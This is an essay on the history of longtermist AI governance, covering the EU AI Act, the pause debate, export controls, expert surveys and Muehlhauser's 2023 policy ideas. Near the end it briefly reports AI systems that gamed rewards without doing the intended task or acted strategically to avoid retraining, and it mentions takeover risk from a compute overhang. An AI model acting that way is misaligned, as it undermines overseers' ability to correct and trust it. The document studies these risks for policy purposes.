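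Others had also asked for the change. The institute's May 2022 paper relied on arguments from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, and noted that the German conservative MEP Axel Voss had suggested a version of its definition. Several member states and parliamentary committees had also proposed texts. Shortly before the French announcement, the institute held a workshop for European Parliament assistants, but the French text came from the Council. There is good evidence that the institute spotted the problem early and took part throughout, but much weaker evidence that France changed course because of the institute.

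The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes it harder to judge how much credit the earlier campaign deserves. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the launch put the regulation of general-purpose AI squarely on the political agenda, and legislators would probably have returned to the subject then even without any earlier campaign. But the draft they returned to already included general-purpose systems, whereas under the Slovenian text they would have had to overturn an exemption. The final Act's rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect in August 2025, according to Meyer (2025).

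Opponents were already lobbying. Google told EU officials in the summer of 2022 that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, because nobody intended them for a specific purpose. Microsoft argued in a co-signed industry letter that year that the Act needed no section on them. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reports both. If everyone worried about extreme risks had stayed out, these companies would still have faced ALLAI and other critics, but fewer people would have been drafting rules for the developers of the largest models.

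The campaign was cheap. The Future of Life Institute spent $4.4 million in 2022, of which about $440,000 (10%) went on staff for advocacy in the EU. Most of its money came from a donation that the programmer Vitalik Buterin had made in 2021, so it could campaign without first persuading Open Philanthropy that the goal was clearly good. This was not a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because no campaigner controlled the result. Three presidencies of the EU Council took three different positions on general-purpose AI in just over a year.

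The institute also worked in the United States, where 5% of its spending went on advocacy staff. It says it contributed to the Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation Act, a bill requiring the president to set up a committee to assess such risks. It also pressed NIST, the government's standards agency, to address extreme risks and general-purpose systems in its voluntary guidance on AI. Jones reports that Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher at the institute, called that guidance a first step towards changing "the practice of the land". These goals were modest, and a committee or a voluntary standard is easier to revise than a treaty.

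The European campaign is a poor test of the fear that talk of danger would set off a race. The institute's May 2022 paper based its case on biased outputs, leaked personal data, extremist content and the cost of compliance for small European firms, not on human extinction. This approach was close to WillPearson's advice to begin with problems that politicians already recognised, and it avoided much of the attention that cautious people feared. The campaign therefore does not show that a public campaign about catastrophic AI would have been safe in 2021.

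The Act gives some support to Flynn's worry about early laws. Its drafters had built it around uses of AI, and by April 2023 they were struggling to fit in models that have no inherent use. Helen Toner of CSET told Perrigo that this was the underlying problem, and that it would probably take years to learn everything GPT-4 could do. The Act's structure had proved hard to change, though legislators could still add to it. But only the people who might have advised the drafters could follow Flynn's remedy of waiting until the picture was clear, because the Commission had chosen its own timetable. Two small groups had pointed out the gap within four months of the first draft.

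## Whether research made the answers clearer

Waiting was worthwhile only if research would show which goals were good. In 2017, Flynn expected that it would. Over the next five years, researchers learned a good deal about when advanced AI might arrive and what its developers would need, but specialists still disagreed about whether slower progress would be safer.

### Less agreement after several years of discussion

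Muehlhauser reported in July 2021 that veterans of the field agreed on very few goals, and that they might agree even less than they had a few years earlier. Some of the open questions in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* were more basic than which policy to pursue. Veterans disagreed about how AI was most likely to lead to catastrophe, and about whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system with human values if developers built it by methods like those already in use. Someone who thinks this is impossible will want to stop developers from building the system, while someone who thinks it is easy will worry more about who controls it.

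Falling agreement does not prove that research had failed, since the field might simply have had more veterans than before, and so more views, as Muehlhauser suggested. But he also wrote that several people, including him, had tried for years to work out which goals were good, and that it wasn't clear the field understood the matter much better as a result. The answers depended on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. To be useful, a study had to be correct, convincing to other people, and thorough enough to act on.

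A reader who had helped governments with long-term decisions replied that hardly anyone had tried. The reader would have expected longtermists who were serious about choosing goals to use the ordinary tools of long-range planning, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises and tabletop games, but had seen very little of this. Longtermists at several organisations, including GovAI and CSET, had told the reader that policy research was not happening or was someone else's job. Muehlhauser agreed that few people were doing such work at any one time, but said that people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions.

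These accounts are compatible, and together they make the lack of progress weaker evidence that research cannot help. By 2021 the field had done only a modest amount of such research, and much of it was unpublished. Outside experts cannot correct a private memo, and later researchers cannot build on it. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* also describes much of the field's key work as unpublished, and estimates that its own coverage is at best about 70% of the research on many questions.

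A 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, also supports the reader. Aird, who co-led AI governance research at the think tank Rethink Priorities, said his team was collecting concrete policy ideas for the American government in one database. He found it "kind of weird" that nobody had done this before, and explained that the field was so small that no one had got round to it. Listing the options was one of the basic steps the reader had found missing two years earlier.

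### What researchers did learn

Muehlhauser listed a dozen examples of work since 2015 that he had found especially informative. Five came from OpenAI, four from Open Philanthropy and two from CSET, and the other was Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Most of the OpenAI and Open Philanthropy work concerned timelines, or estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. OpenAI's papers covered, among other things, the growth in computing used to train AI systems and how performance improves with more of it.

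One of the Open Philanthropy reports used very little information about AI itself. It based its forecast on how long people had been trying to build such systems without success. The simplest rule of this kind, which is cruder than the report's own method, says that after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, people had failed for 65 years by 2021, so the chance of success by 2036 would be 15/81, or about 19%. That is probably too high, because the same rule would have given even odds of success in the first year. Other researchers estimated how much computation it had taken for evolution to produce human intelligence, or extrapolated from tests of AI systems.

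The results still varied widely. Aird put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at roughly 50%, but said he would not be shocked if it took five years or 120. According to Hear This Idea, AI risk specialists whom he and a colleague surveyed put even odds at about 2042, while mainstream machine learning researchers put them at about 2060. With a range that wide, nobody could say whether the field had time for five more years of study. A better estimate would also not have shown whether most policies would help or do harm, because AI arriving soon would make a good law more urgent but would also make a bad one do its damage sooner.

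CSET's work on semiconductors described the supply chain for computer chips and the policies that governments might apply to it. Only a few companies make the best chips or the machines that produce them, so governments can count and restrict chips much more easily than ideas. The work gave the field specific goals to assess, such as tracking where the chips are, though it did not show that governments should restrict chips.

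Researchers had followed Flynn's order fairly closely. According to *Advanced AI governance*, most of the field's research aimed to reduce uncertainty about how AI would develop, who would build it and which kinds of governance would be feasible. There had been less organised work on concrete proposals.

### The survey of October and November 2022

Open Philanthropy commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 of them (47%) responded. They rated 53 intermediate goals and described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI well. They also estimated the risk of catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive. Aird, who helped run the survey, thought respondents had spent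 several hours on it on average.

Rethink Priorities asks readers of the full results to follow a policy on sharing them, but Aird described many of the findings in his public interview. Respondents rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, how worried or excited they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. They were asked to assume that the funder would be as sensible as usual, but not to treat its interest in a goal as evidence that the goal was good. A high score therefore meant that careful spending looked helpful to respondents, who might still have feared a clumsy campaign for the same goal.

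Among the goals they liked best were:

- securing and monitoring very large clusters of AI chips around the world
- more American or British government spending on security features in those chips
- convincing more people in leading AI companies that advanced AI poses massive risks
- better coordination among those companies
- a lower chance of war between great powers

Respondents disliked the idea of more American or British government spending on AI research in general, though they liked spending on safety research. Making AI providers more liable for harm caused by their products ranked roughly among the top 15 goals. Flynn had listed both issues as undecided in 2017. By 2022, specialists tended to favor one answer to at least two of his five questions, although his question about liability was specifically about strict liability.

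Respondents were far from unanimous. Aird recalled that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 12% of respondents would have been at least a little worried about a goal with an average score of +1 ("a little excited"). The figure would have been about 3% for an average of +2 and about 35% for an average of zero. The survey also asked how likely more research or debate was to change each answer, and a typical respondent answered near the middle of the scale.

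Aird concluded that the community on average wanted to start on some things, even though every listed goal had significant plausible downsides. The agreement may look larger than it was, because the survey's designers left out most of the goals they considered bad. Nobody had asked the same questions in 2017 or 2021, so we can't measure whether opinion had converged.

One critic argued online that a poll is the wrong way to find out which goals are valuable. In the critic's view, researchers should start from the outcome they want, such as surviving advanced AI, and reason backwards to what it would require. The critic also recommended looking for the main obstacles, getting other people to attack the plan, and gathering information about the available options. Done well, the critic thought, this might turn up valuable goals that nobody had thought of. The critic allowed that a survey can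 still be useful for showing people what others think.

The objection is largely right, since 107 people who have read the same few arguments do not provide 107 separate checks on them. The survey did, however, ask respondents to suggest their own goals, and they proposed independent auditors for AI companies. Aird himself suggested that people reason backwards by choosing several theories of victory, weighting each one, and asking which goals would help or harm it, but respondents did not rate the 53 goals this way.

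In another survey, experts agreed much more about what AI companies should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about safety practices in *New Survey*. The respondents overwhelmingly supported assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, and letting outsiders audit models. The two surveys are not directly comparable because the questions and respondents differed. Still, people can support a safety test without first deciding whether AI should advance faster or slower.

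The Rethink Priorities results also soon became dated. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of the organisers noted that the survey predated ChatGPT and that later events had opened opportunities for policy, so readers might notice some odd omissions.

### Is slower progress safer?

The most important disagreement was still about the pace of AI progress. In his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He wrote that AI safety worked like this, since two of its largest teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest developers.

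Yet many safety researchers believed that the best hope was to delay superintelligent AI until someone knew how to align it. On that view, they might do better to copy the environmentalists, disapprove of friends who advanced AI, and press for regulation. Even burdensome rules that an economist might call a failure could serve this purpose. Alexander observed that European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

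Alexander's essay also gave reasons against slowing down. According to Grace's summary in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the first was that safety campaigners would mostly slow the United States, so people elsewhere would build the decisive systems. Alexander later described the essay as an overview of other people's opinions and asked readers not to cite it as an authority against slowing AI.

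Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought that people around her had dismissed the idea of slowing down AI too easily. Someone who fears that a rival will build a catastrophic machine can try to build a safe one first, or try to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. She thought the second approach was obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration. She admitted that she saw only a small part of a large community, and that people in Washington might be having different conversations. But if she was right about the lack of interest, few people had seriously studied slowing down, so the field's failure to agree about pace does not show that research could not have helped.

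Even so, the question is hard, because a legislator needs to know how far careful developers are ahead of careless ones and whom a rule will slow. Suppose the lead is three years. A rule that delays only the careful developers by two years gives them more time for safety work and leaves them a year ahead, but a four-year delay puts the careless developers a year in front.

A pause that covers everyone avoids this problem but may create another, because chips can keep improving while developers wait. If the computing power available for one training run doubles every year, a developer can use eight times as much after three years. AI could then advance in a sudden jump, leaving less time to notice faults. Some critics of Grace's proposal thought this overhang would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. Rules that also limited the supply of chips would reduce this effect.

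People also disagreed about when slowing AI would do the most good. In April 2023, Muehlhauser wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that creating the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period was more important than slowing it immediately. He preferred policies that would also reduce the risks directly over policies that only bought time. Officials may be more willing to slow AI once they can see the danger, but by then companies may have more money and more customers who depend on them.

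The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause drew more attention to the question. *Debate series* described the letter as unlikely to succeed but said it raised many uncertainties worth discussing, and invited people to debate them on the Effective Altruism Forum that September. It lists eleven people who agreed to take part, including a pause campaigner, safety researchers and an anonymous employee of a major AI company.

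Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, gave two reasons to oppose a pause, only the second of which is a case of sign uncertainty. First, she thought governments were unlikely ever to establish a global pause that achieved what its supporters wanted. Second, she thought a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it worldwide would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

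Belrose also expected a pause to hold back safety research. Without experiments on more powerful models, researchers might come to accept theories that sounded plausible but were false. She believed some earlier theoretical work had already misled researchers and the public in this way. Others expected the extra time to help, so the dispute was partly about how safety research makes progress.

Her worry about tyranny depends on how closely governments would have to watch people. If only huge clusters of chips can train dangerous models, inspectors can watch a limited number of sites, but enforcement would have to reach many more computers if better algorithms later let small companies train such models. A short pause might therefore need much less intrusive policing than a permanent one.

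Other contributors to *AI pause debate* took very different positions. Greg Colbourn called a global halt the only reasonable hope, while Aaron Scher argued that getting dangerous AI later was not obviously better. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. They agreed somewhat more about what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some threshold, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and would allow smaller models or send them to a regulator.

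The question remains unsettled. In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter urging governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims and found evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considered other parts of the case less clear. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with several colleagues, then proposed measures that officials should have little cause to regret later. This approach resembles Flynn's search for robustly good actions, though he had found only four.

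Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, finds only two clear recommendations and calls the rest of near-term AI policy "confusing". He warns that some proposals look excellent until someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Garfinkel had asked for this kind of analysis in 2017.

### Export controls and subsidies

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Matheny took part in the preparatory work, and CSET had earlier studied the supply chain. This is reasonable evidence that people connected with CSET helped prepare the policy, but it does not show that the government acted because of any particular CSET report.

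It also doesn't show that CSET set out to promote a contest with China. In a later forum discussion, one participant remembered CSET under Matheny as strongly opposed to escalation, and credited its early research with showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed. Such research can be used either way, since an official who learns that China depends on foreign suppliers may worry less about being overtaken, or may see where a restriction would do the most damage.

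Aird used the controls to illustrate how a policy can help one plan and harm another. They would probably help if the United States and its allies used their power to prevent unsafe AI, because more of the ability to develop AI would stay in those countries. They would probably make a worldwide agreement harder by increasing tension with China, but they could also help bring one about by giving the United States more leverage.

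Suppose, as an invented example, that the plan led by the United States has a weight of 20% and the worldwide agreement 15%. If the controls are worth +10 to the plan and −12 to the agreement, their total value is 0.20 × 10 − 0.15 × 12 = +0.2. With the weights reversed, the total is 0.15 × 10 − 0.20 × 12 = −0.9. But if the leverage works and the controls are worth +3 to the agreement, both totals are positive, at 2.45 and 2.1. In this example, learning how China responds is more useful than arguing about the weights, but researchers could observe much of that response only after the controls were in force.

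In 2023 Muehlhauser still saw "both pros and cons" in the controls and left them off his list of proposals. He thought they might be a necessary complement to some of the policies he did propose. For example, restricting exports of chipmaking equipment helps preserve a single supply chain where governments could later apply safety measures. He also warned that officials with technical knowledge would probably have to keep updating the rules.

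In the spring of 2022 he weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and funding for AI research. A year later he weakly expected both to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, but he added that further analysis could change his mind back.

A little new evidence can reverse a judgement like this when large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a subsidy does 10 units of good by strengthening the American lead and 8 units of harm by speeding up AI, for a total of +2. If a new study raises the estimate of harm to 11, the total becomes −1. A researcher would have to estimate both effects quite accurately to get the sign right, and Muehlhauser described such effects as difficult to estimate.

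People who favoured waiting can point out that anyone who campaigned for subsidies in 2022 because of Muehlhauser's earlier view would have been promoting something he thought harmful a year later. But Muehlhauser had moved from one weak opinion to another, and the case for waiting assumed a much clearer answer than that. His new view did match the survey respondents' dislike of general spending on AI research.

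He was less sure about high-skill immigration, which moves talented people between countries without creating more of them. These people might still advance AI faster in the United States than they would have elsewhere. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response readers discussed alongside Muehlhauser's list, asked why the list contained so many regulations while government subsidies got off "scot-free". Cowen suggested ironically that it might be easier to shut down all high-skilled immigration. Muehlhauser had expressed doubts about subsidies in a footnote but had not proposed ending any, although ending government support for AI is an obvious option to consider if faster progress is dangerous.

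Alexander has since tried to estimate how much safety rules would reduce the American lead over China. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his argument that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, while safety rules add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. If a developer with a fixed budget could buy 2% less computing, the American advantage would fall only from 10 times to about 9.8. Export policy could have a far larger effect, moving the advantage anywhere between 1.7 and 30 times. He also called it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting chip sales there.

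If those figures are roughly right, modest safety rules would do little to help China take the lead, which answers part of the objection Alexander reported in 2022. The figures do not answer the objection to a pause, which would cost developers far more than 2%. They also do not show whether a larger American lead makes catastrophe less likely, so people who accept all of Alexander's numbers can still disagree about export controls.

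## Why the stance changed in 2023

On 17 April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of policy goals that he tentatively thought would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. He opened the post by quoting his remark, from about two years earlier, that it was difficult to know which goals would clearly help. He then wrote, "Much has changed since then", but did not say what. We have to infer his reasons from the order of events, the policies he chose, and what other people in the field said.

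### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, which asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide stop to large new training runs. Muehlhauser's list followed in April.

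US politicians became involved soon afterwards. According to The Republic of Agora (2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified before Congress on 16 May about the risks of rapid AI development. On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 21 June Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation.

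In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described how governments might regulate the most capable models. Its 24 contributors came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities. Two of them, Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, had commented on drafts of Flynn's essay in 2017. In November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

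Muehlhauser published his list before the hearing, the extinction statement and Schumer's speech, so none of these can have prompted it. Holden Karnofsky, also at Open Philanthropy, changed direction that spring too. The Open Philanthropy newsletter that announced the list reported that he was taking three months' leave to study safety standards that could prevent companies from deploying dangerous systems. In 2016 Karnofsky had thought that government regulation would probably be unhelpful. He had not necessarily reversed that opinion, since companies can adopt standards without a law, but he was now working on specific rules.

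### The twelve ideas

Muehlhauser listed his ideas in no particular order. They fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Let the government see and control who builds the largest models | Track advanced chips and license large clusters of them; license the development of frontier models; control the export of those models |
| Make developers take precautions | Information security rules; safety tests, some by an independent auditor; incident reporting; clearer liability for harm |
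| Make it possible to stop | Security features on chips; ways to shut down large clusters quickly |
| Help safety work along | Fund specific kinds of safety research; fund defensive information security; let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law |

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. Muehlhauser suggested identifying them by the amount of computing power used to train them, for example the amount that $1 billion could buy in 2023.

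Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Under Muehlhauser's proposal, the government would track every chip above a certain capability and require a license from anyone who brought large numbers of them together. The developer would need another license for the model itself, which would make it easier to enforce rules on security and testing. Without the tracking, a developer could avoid these requirements by using an undeclared cluster.

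Counting chips could work because small clusters, which are much easier to hide, would take years to train very large models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested regulating models that take more than about 10^26 operations to train, which they thought would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. If, for illustration, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 25,000 chips would need 10^26 / (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds, or about four months. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years.

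The threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and the rules would no longer cover it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to lower the threshold over time. They also noted that someone could further train an openly released model that was just below the threshold, so they suggested minimal requirements for the open release of somewhat smaller models.

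They also gave an example of how the results of testing could decide what a developer may do with a model. Assessors, including some from outside the company, would look for dangerous abilities and check how reliably the model does what its developer intends. They would then put it into one of four categories:

| Finding | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Answers school-level biology questions | Release it without special limits |
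| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Reads and summarises biology research as well as a person, without new insights | Release it, keep its files from high-risk parties, and watch it for perhaps a year |
| Some severe risks and some safe uses | Helps design vaccines, but can also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with identity checks, limits on its uses and strict monitoring |
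| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce enough | Designs a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and orders its manufacture | Withhold it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

The tests were immature in 2023. Evaluators mostly chose a bad behaviour and tried by hand to provoke it, so a failure to provoke it could mean that the model was safe or that the evaluator was not skilled enough. Anderljung and colleagues warned that shallow audits could give false assurance.

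The last of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas was much simpler. He wanted large clusters to have a power cutoff that attackers could not reach through a network. As far as he knew, most data centres had no such cutoff, and he noted that the lack of an off switch had made a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg worse.

Muehlhauser deliberately left out several policies, including export controls on chips and the subsidies he had recently turned against. He thought a national research cloud, which would give more researchers access to large amounts of computing, was probably unhelpful because it would speed up AI research in general and enable more people to train dangerously large models. He believed the world needed global regulation, but he had not seen a proposal for a new treaty or international body that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States should adopt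 an effective policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join.

### Caveats and objections

Muehlhauser hedged the list heavily. He spoke only for himself, not for Open Philanthropy or the AI company Anthropic, where he was an unpaid board member with no shares. He said that none of the policies had received enough scrutiny, and that there were many ways any of them could do more harm than good. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately.

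He also left out most of his reasoning and wrote that the post should therefore not convince anyone. Yet he asked readers with useful skills, contacts or money to tell him if they wanted to develop or advocate for the ideas, whereas two years earlier he had mostly advised people to prepare.

In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen accepted some of the proposals if officials applied them liberally. He pointed out that new iPhone models also need regulatory consent, and that this has not held back progress much. He was less sure about licenses and testing, because he did not know how strict the standard would be or who would apply it.

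Cowen strongly opposed security features on chips, which he described as "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned". He expected them to drive a lot of activity underground and damage the reputation of effective altruism. He also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list, and opposed making suppliers of general-purpose technology liable for harm.

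Two of these objections repeat worries that cautious longtermists had already raised. Karnofsky had feared in 2016 that regulation would push research underground, and people in the field worried that a premature campaign would damage their credibility. The charge of total surveillance seems exaggerated, since Muehlhauser's proposal as written covered only cutting-edge chips. But he also wanted features that could monitor chips, limit their use or shut them down remotely. If better algorithms made ordinary computers dangerous, officials would have a reason to extend those features to ordinary computers, which would bring the policy closer to the surveillance Cowen described.

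### Half of the experts

The day after he published the list, Muehlhauser added a paragraph explaining why he supported regulation. He thought the United States generally over-regulates and most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. But he believed ambitious regulation is justified when 50% of the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance that it will lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

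That claim referred to "50% of the experts" when Lizka (2023) copied the post on 19 April in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. Muehlhauser's own page now has "50% of the (survey-responding) experts", which is more accurate.

The figure matches a result in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) replied, some only in part. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from extremely good, such as people flourishing much more than before, to extremely bad, such as extinction.

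Forty-eight percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%, so Muehlhauser's claim is roughly right if a "reasonable chance" means 10%. However, the median answer was 5%, and a quarter gave 0%.

Nobody knows what the other 83% would have answered. If they were half as likely as the respondents to give 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.17 × 48% + 0.83 × 24%, or about 28%. The respondents were also experts in building AI systems, not necessarily in forecasting how those systems will affect society. One pair of results suggests their answers were rough. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5% in one random group, but 10% in another group asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

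Later results were somewhat less alarming. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* cites a rerun of the survey in which 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

Even a lower figure might justify regulation, given the stakes. But the survey cannot explain why Muehlhauser changed his position in 2023, because the median was also 5% in 2016, when most of his circle thought it was too early to regulate. The researchers' views on what to do had changed more, with the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rising from 49% to 69%.

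### Open Philanthropy's later account

In their retrospective on Open Philanthropy's approach, Berger and Oehlsen named four changes in the field since the early years. AI had advanced rapidly, more people agreed about the worst risks, researchers had begun to find evidence of those risks in real systems, and governments had come to see AI as important to their rivalry with one another.

To illustrate rapid progress, Berger and Oehlsen noted that companies spent more than $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure. To show wider agreement, they cited company heads who acknowledged catastrophic risk and prominent researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had moved into safety work. Their new evidence included AI systems that had found ways to earn a reward without doing the intended task, or had behaved strategically to avoid retraining. They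 also mentioned AI systems' rapid improvement in virology.

These are good reasons for a funder to support AI policy in 2025, but many of them came too late to explain the change in April 2023. The company heads signed the extinction statement six weeks after Muehlhauser's list came out, and the spending figure is from the following year. An organisation looking back can easily mix its original reasons for changing course with reasons that appeared later.

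The fourth change could also support the old caution. Berger and Oehlsen think it is very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. In 2020, Muehlhauser's main example of a policy that might backfire was regulation that moves development to less careful states. That would be a more serious problem if those states were now competing harder.

### Whether the effects of policies had become clearer

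Research showing which policies do more good than harm would have given Muehlhauser a simple reason to change his mind. Specialists in the Rethink Priorities survey favoured monitoring large clusters of chips and building security features into them. Muehlhauser's list includes both ideas, and he referred readers to that survey. The specialists answered before ChatGPT came out, so some support for these policies came from the field's own discussions rather than the excitement of 2023.

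Muehlhauser cited no finding that settled whether his policy ideas would help. He thought many experts opposed each of them, and he still called the effects of policies difficult to estimate.

The policies had become more specific. In 2020 he asked whether "tighter regulation" in general would reduce the risk. By 2023 he was proposing ways to find out what developers were doing, make them take particular precautions, and stop them in an emergency. Requiring companies to report accidents is probably useful whether AI should advance faster or slower. A licensing requirement for training models is more doubtful, since it could slow careful developers while others carry on.

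The GovAI survey published in June 2023 shows a similar difference. Schuett and colleagues found that only 4.5% of ratings expressed disagreement with a safety practice. The most disputed of the 50 practices, with 16.2% opposed, was that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. This practice comes closest to the old argument about pace. The researchers picked the experts themselves and included Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dafoe, so the sample was not an independent check on the circle's opinions.

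### The cost of further delay

The case for waiting weakens as transformative AI gets closer. Anderljung and colleagues argued this directly, writing that effective regulation takes a long time to set up while AI advances quickly. They concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Muehlhauser mentioned "recent AI advances" but gave no new estimate of when transformative AI would arrive.

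Forecasts may not have moved enough to change the decision. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and in the 2022 survey that date was only two years earlier, 2059. Those answers came before ChatGPT, and some people in the field shortened their estimates afterwards. But Open Philanthropy had been planning since 2016 for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By 2023 about a third of that time had passed, so the remaining years of study mattered more even to someone whose forecast had stayed the same.

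### Requests from policymakers

Muehlhauser came closest to explaining his timing when he wrote that "many people have been asking me for these kinds of policy ideas". He did not say who they were, and they may have included colleagues or journalists as well as officials. Within weeks, though, there was plenty of demand from officials.

Schumer said in June 2023 that he had heard the calls to act. In August, the Lowdown Blog (2023) reported that officials had few specific proposals and tended to offer broad ideas or ask for further study. GovAI's 2023 annual report said that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply". GovAI is a policy research centre and has an interest in saying so, but the Lowdown Blog's independent account from Washington supports the claim.

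Because of this demand, a campaigner should compare a policy with what legislators would otherwise pass, which may not be the same as no law. As an invented example, suppose a carefully drafted law has a 55% chance of being worth +20 and a 45% chance of being worth −20. Its expected value is 0.55 × 20 − 0.45 × 20 = +2, which hardly justifies a campaign if the alternative is no law. But if legislators would otherwise pass a careless law worth −10, the careful one is an improvement of 12. Even a law with an expected value of −5 would be better than the careless one.

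So someone could remain just as unsure about a policy and still have a good reason to propose it. The argument depends on legislators intending to act. If they hold hearings but never pass a law, the policy should still be compared with having no law, as before.

### A definite thing to regulate

In 2017 nobody could say which future systems a law should cover. By 2023 the leading developers were all training large general-purpose models on large clusters of chips, so legislators could base a rule on an amount of computing without knowing exactly what the next model could do. Muehlhauser could also point to existing examples, since the 2022 export controls had already defined a class of advanced chips and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described safety tests by outsiders.

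Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of frontier AI, which set what the rules would cover, was not precise enough for a law, and some of them preferred a different one. The models of 2023 did not yet appear to them to have the dangerous abilities they worried about, so they wanted to regulate the next generation on the assumption that it might have them.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 made large models familiar to legislators, but cautious longtermists had already known for about three years about the kind of system they would later want to license. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, and the Cambridge researchers who commented on the EU's draft law used it as an example in 2021. The existence of large models therefore cannot by itself explain why the stance changed in 2023.

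New demand for policy proposals explains the timing of Muehlhauser's post better than new knowledge about the proposals' effects. He mentioned the demand himself, and it grew quickly after ChatGPT's release, while he continued to warn that his ideas might do harm. The earlier research and the existence of large models help explain what he proposed. The potential harm from delay probably mattered too, but his post contains little direct evidence that it did.

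### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, also turned to policy in 2023, but for a different reason. According to MIRI (2024), its founders had set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want.

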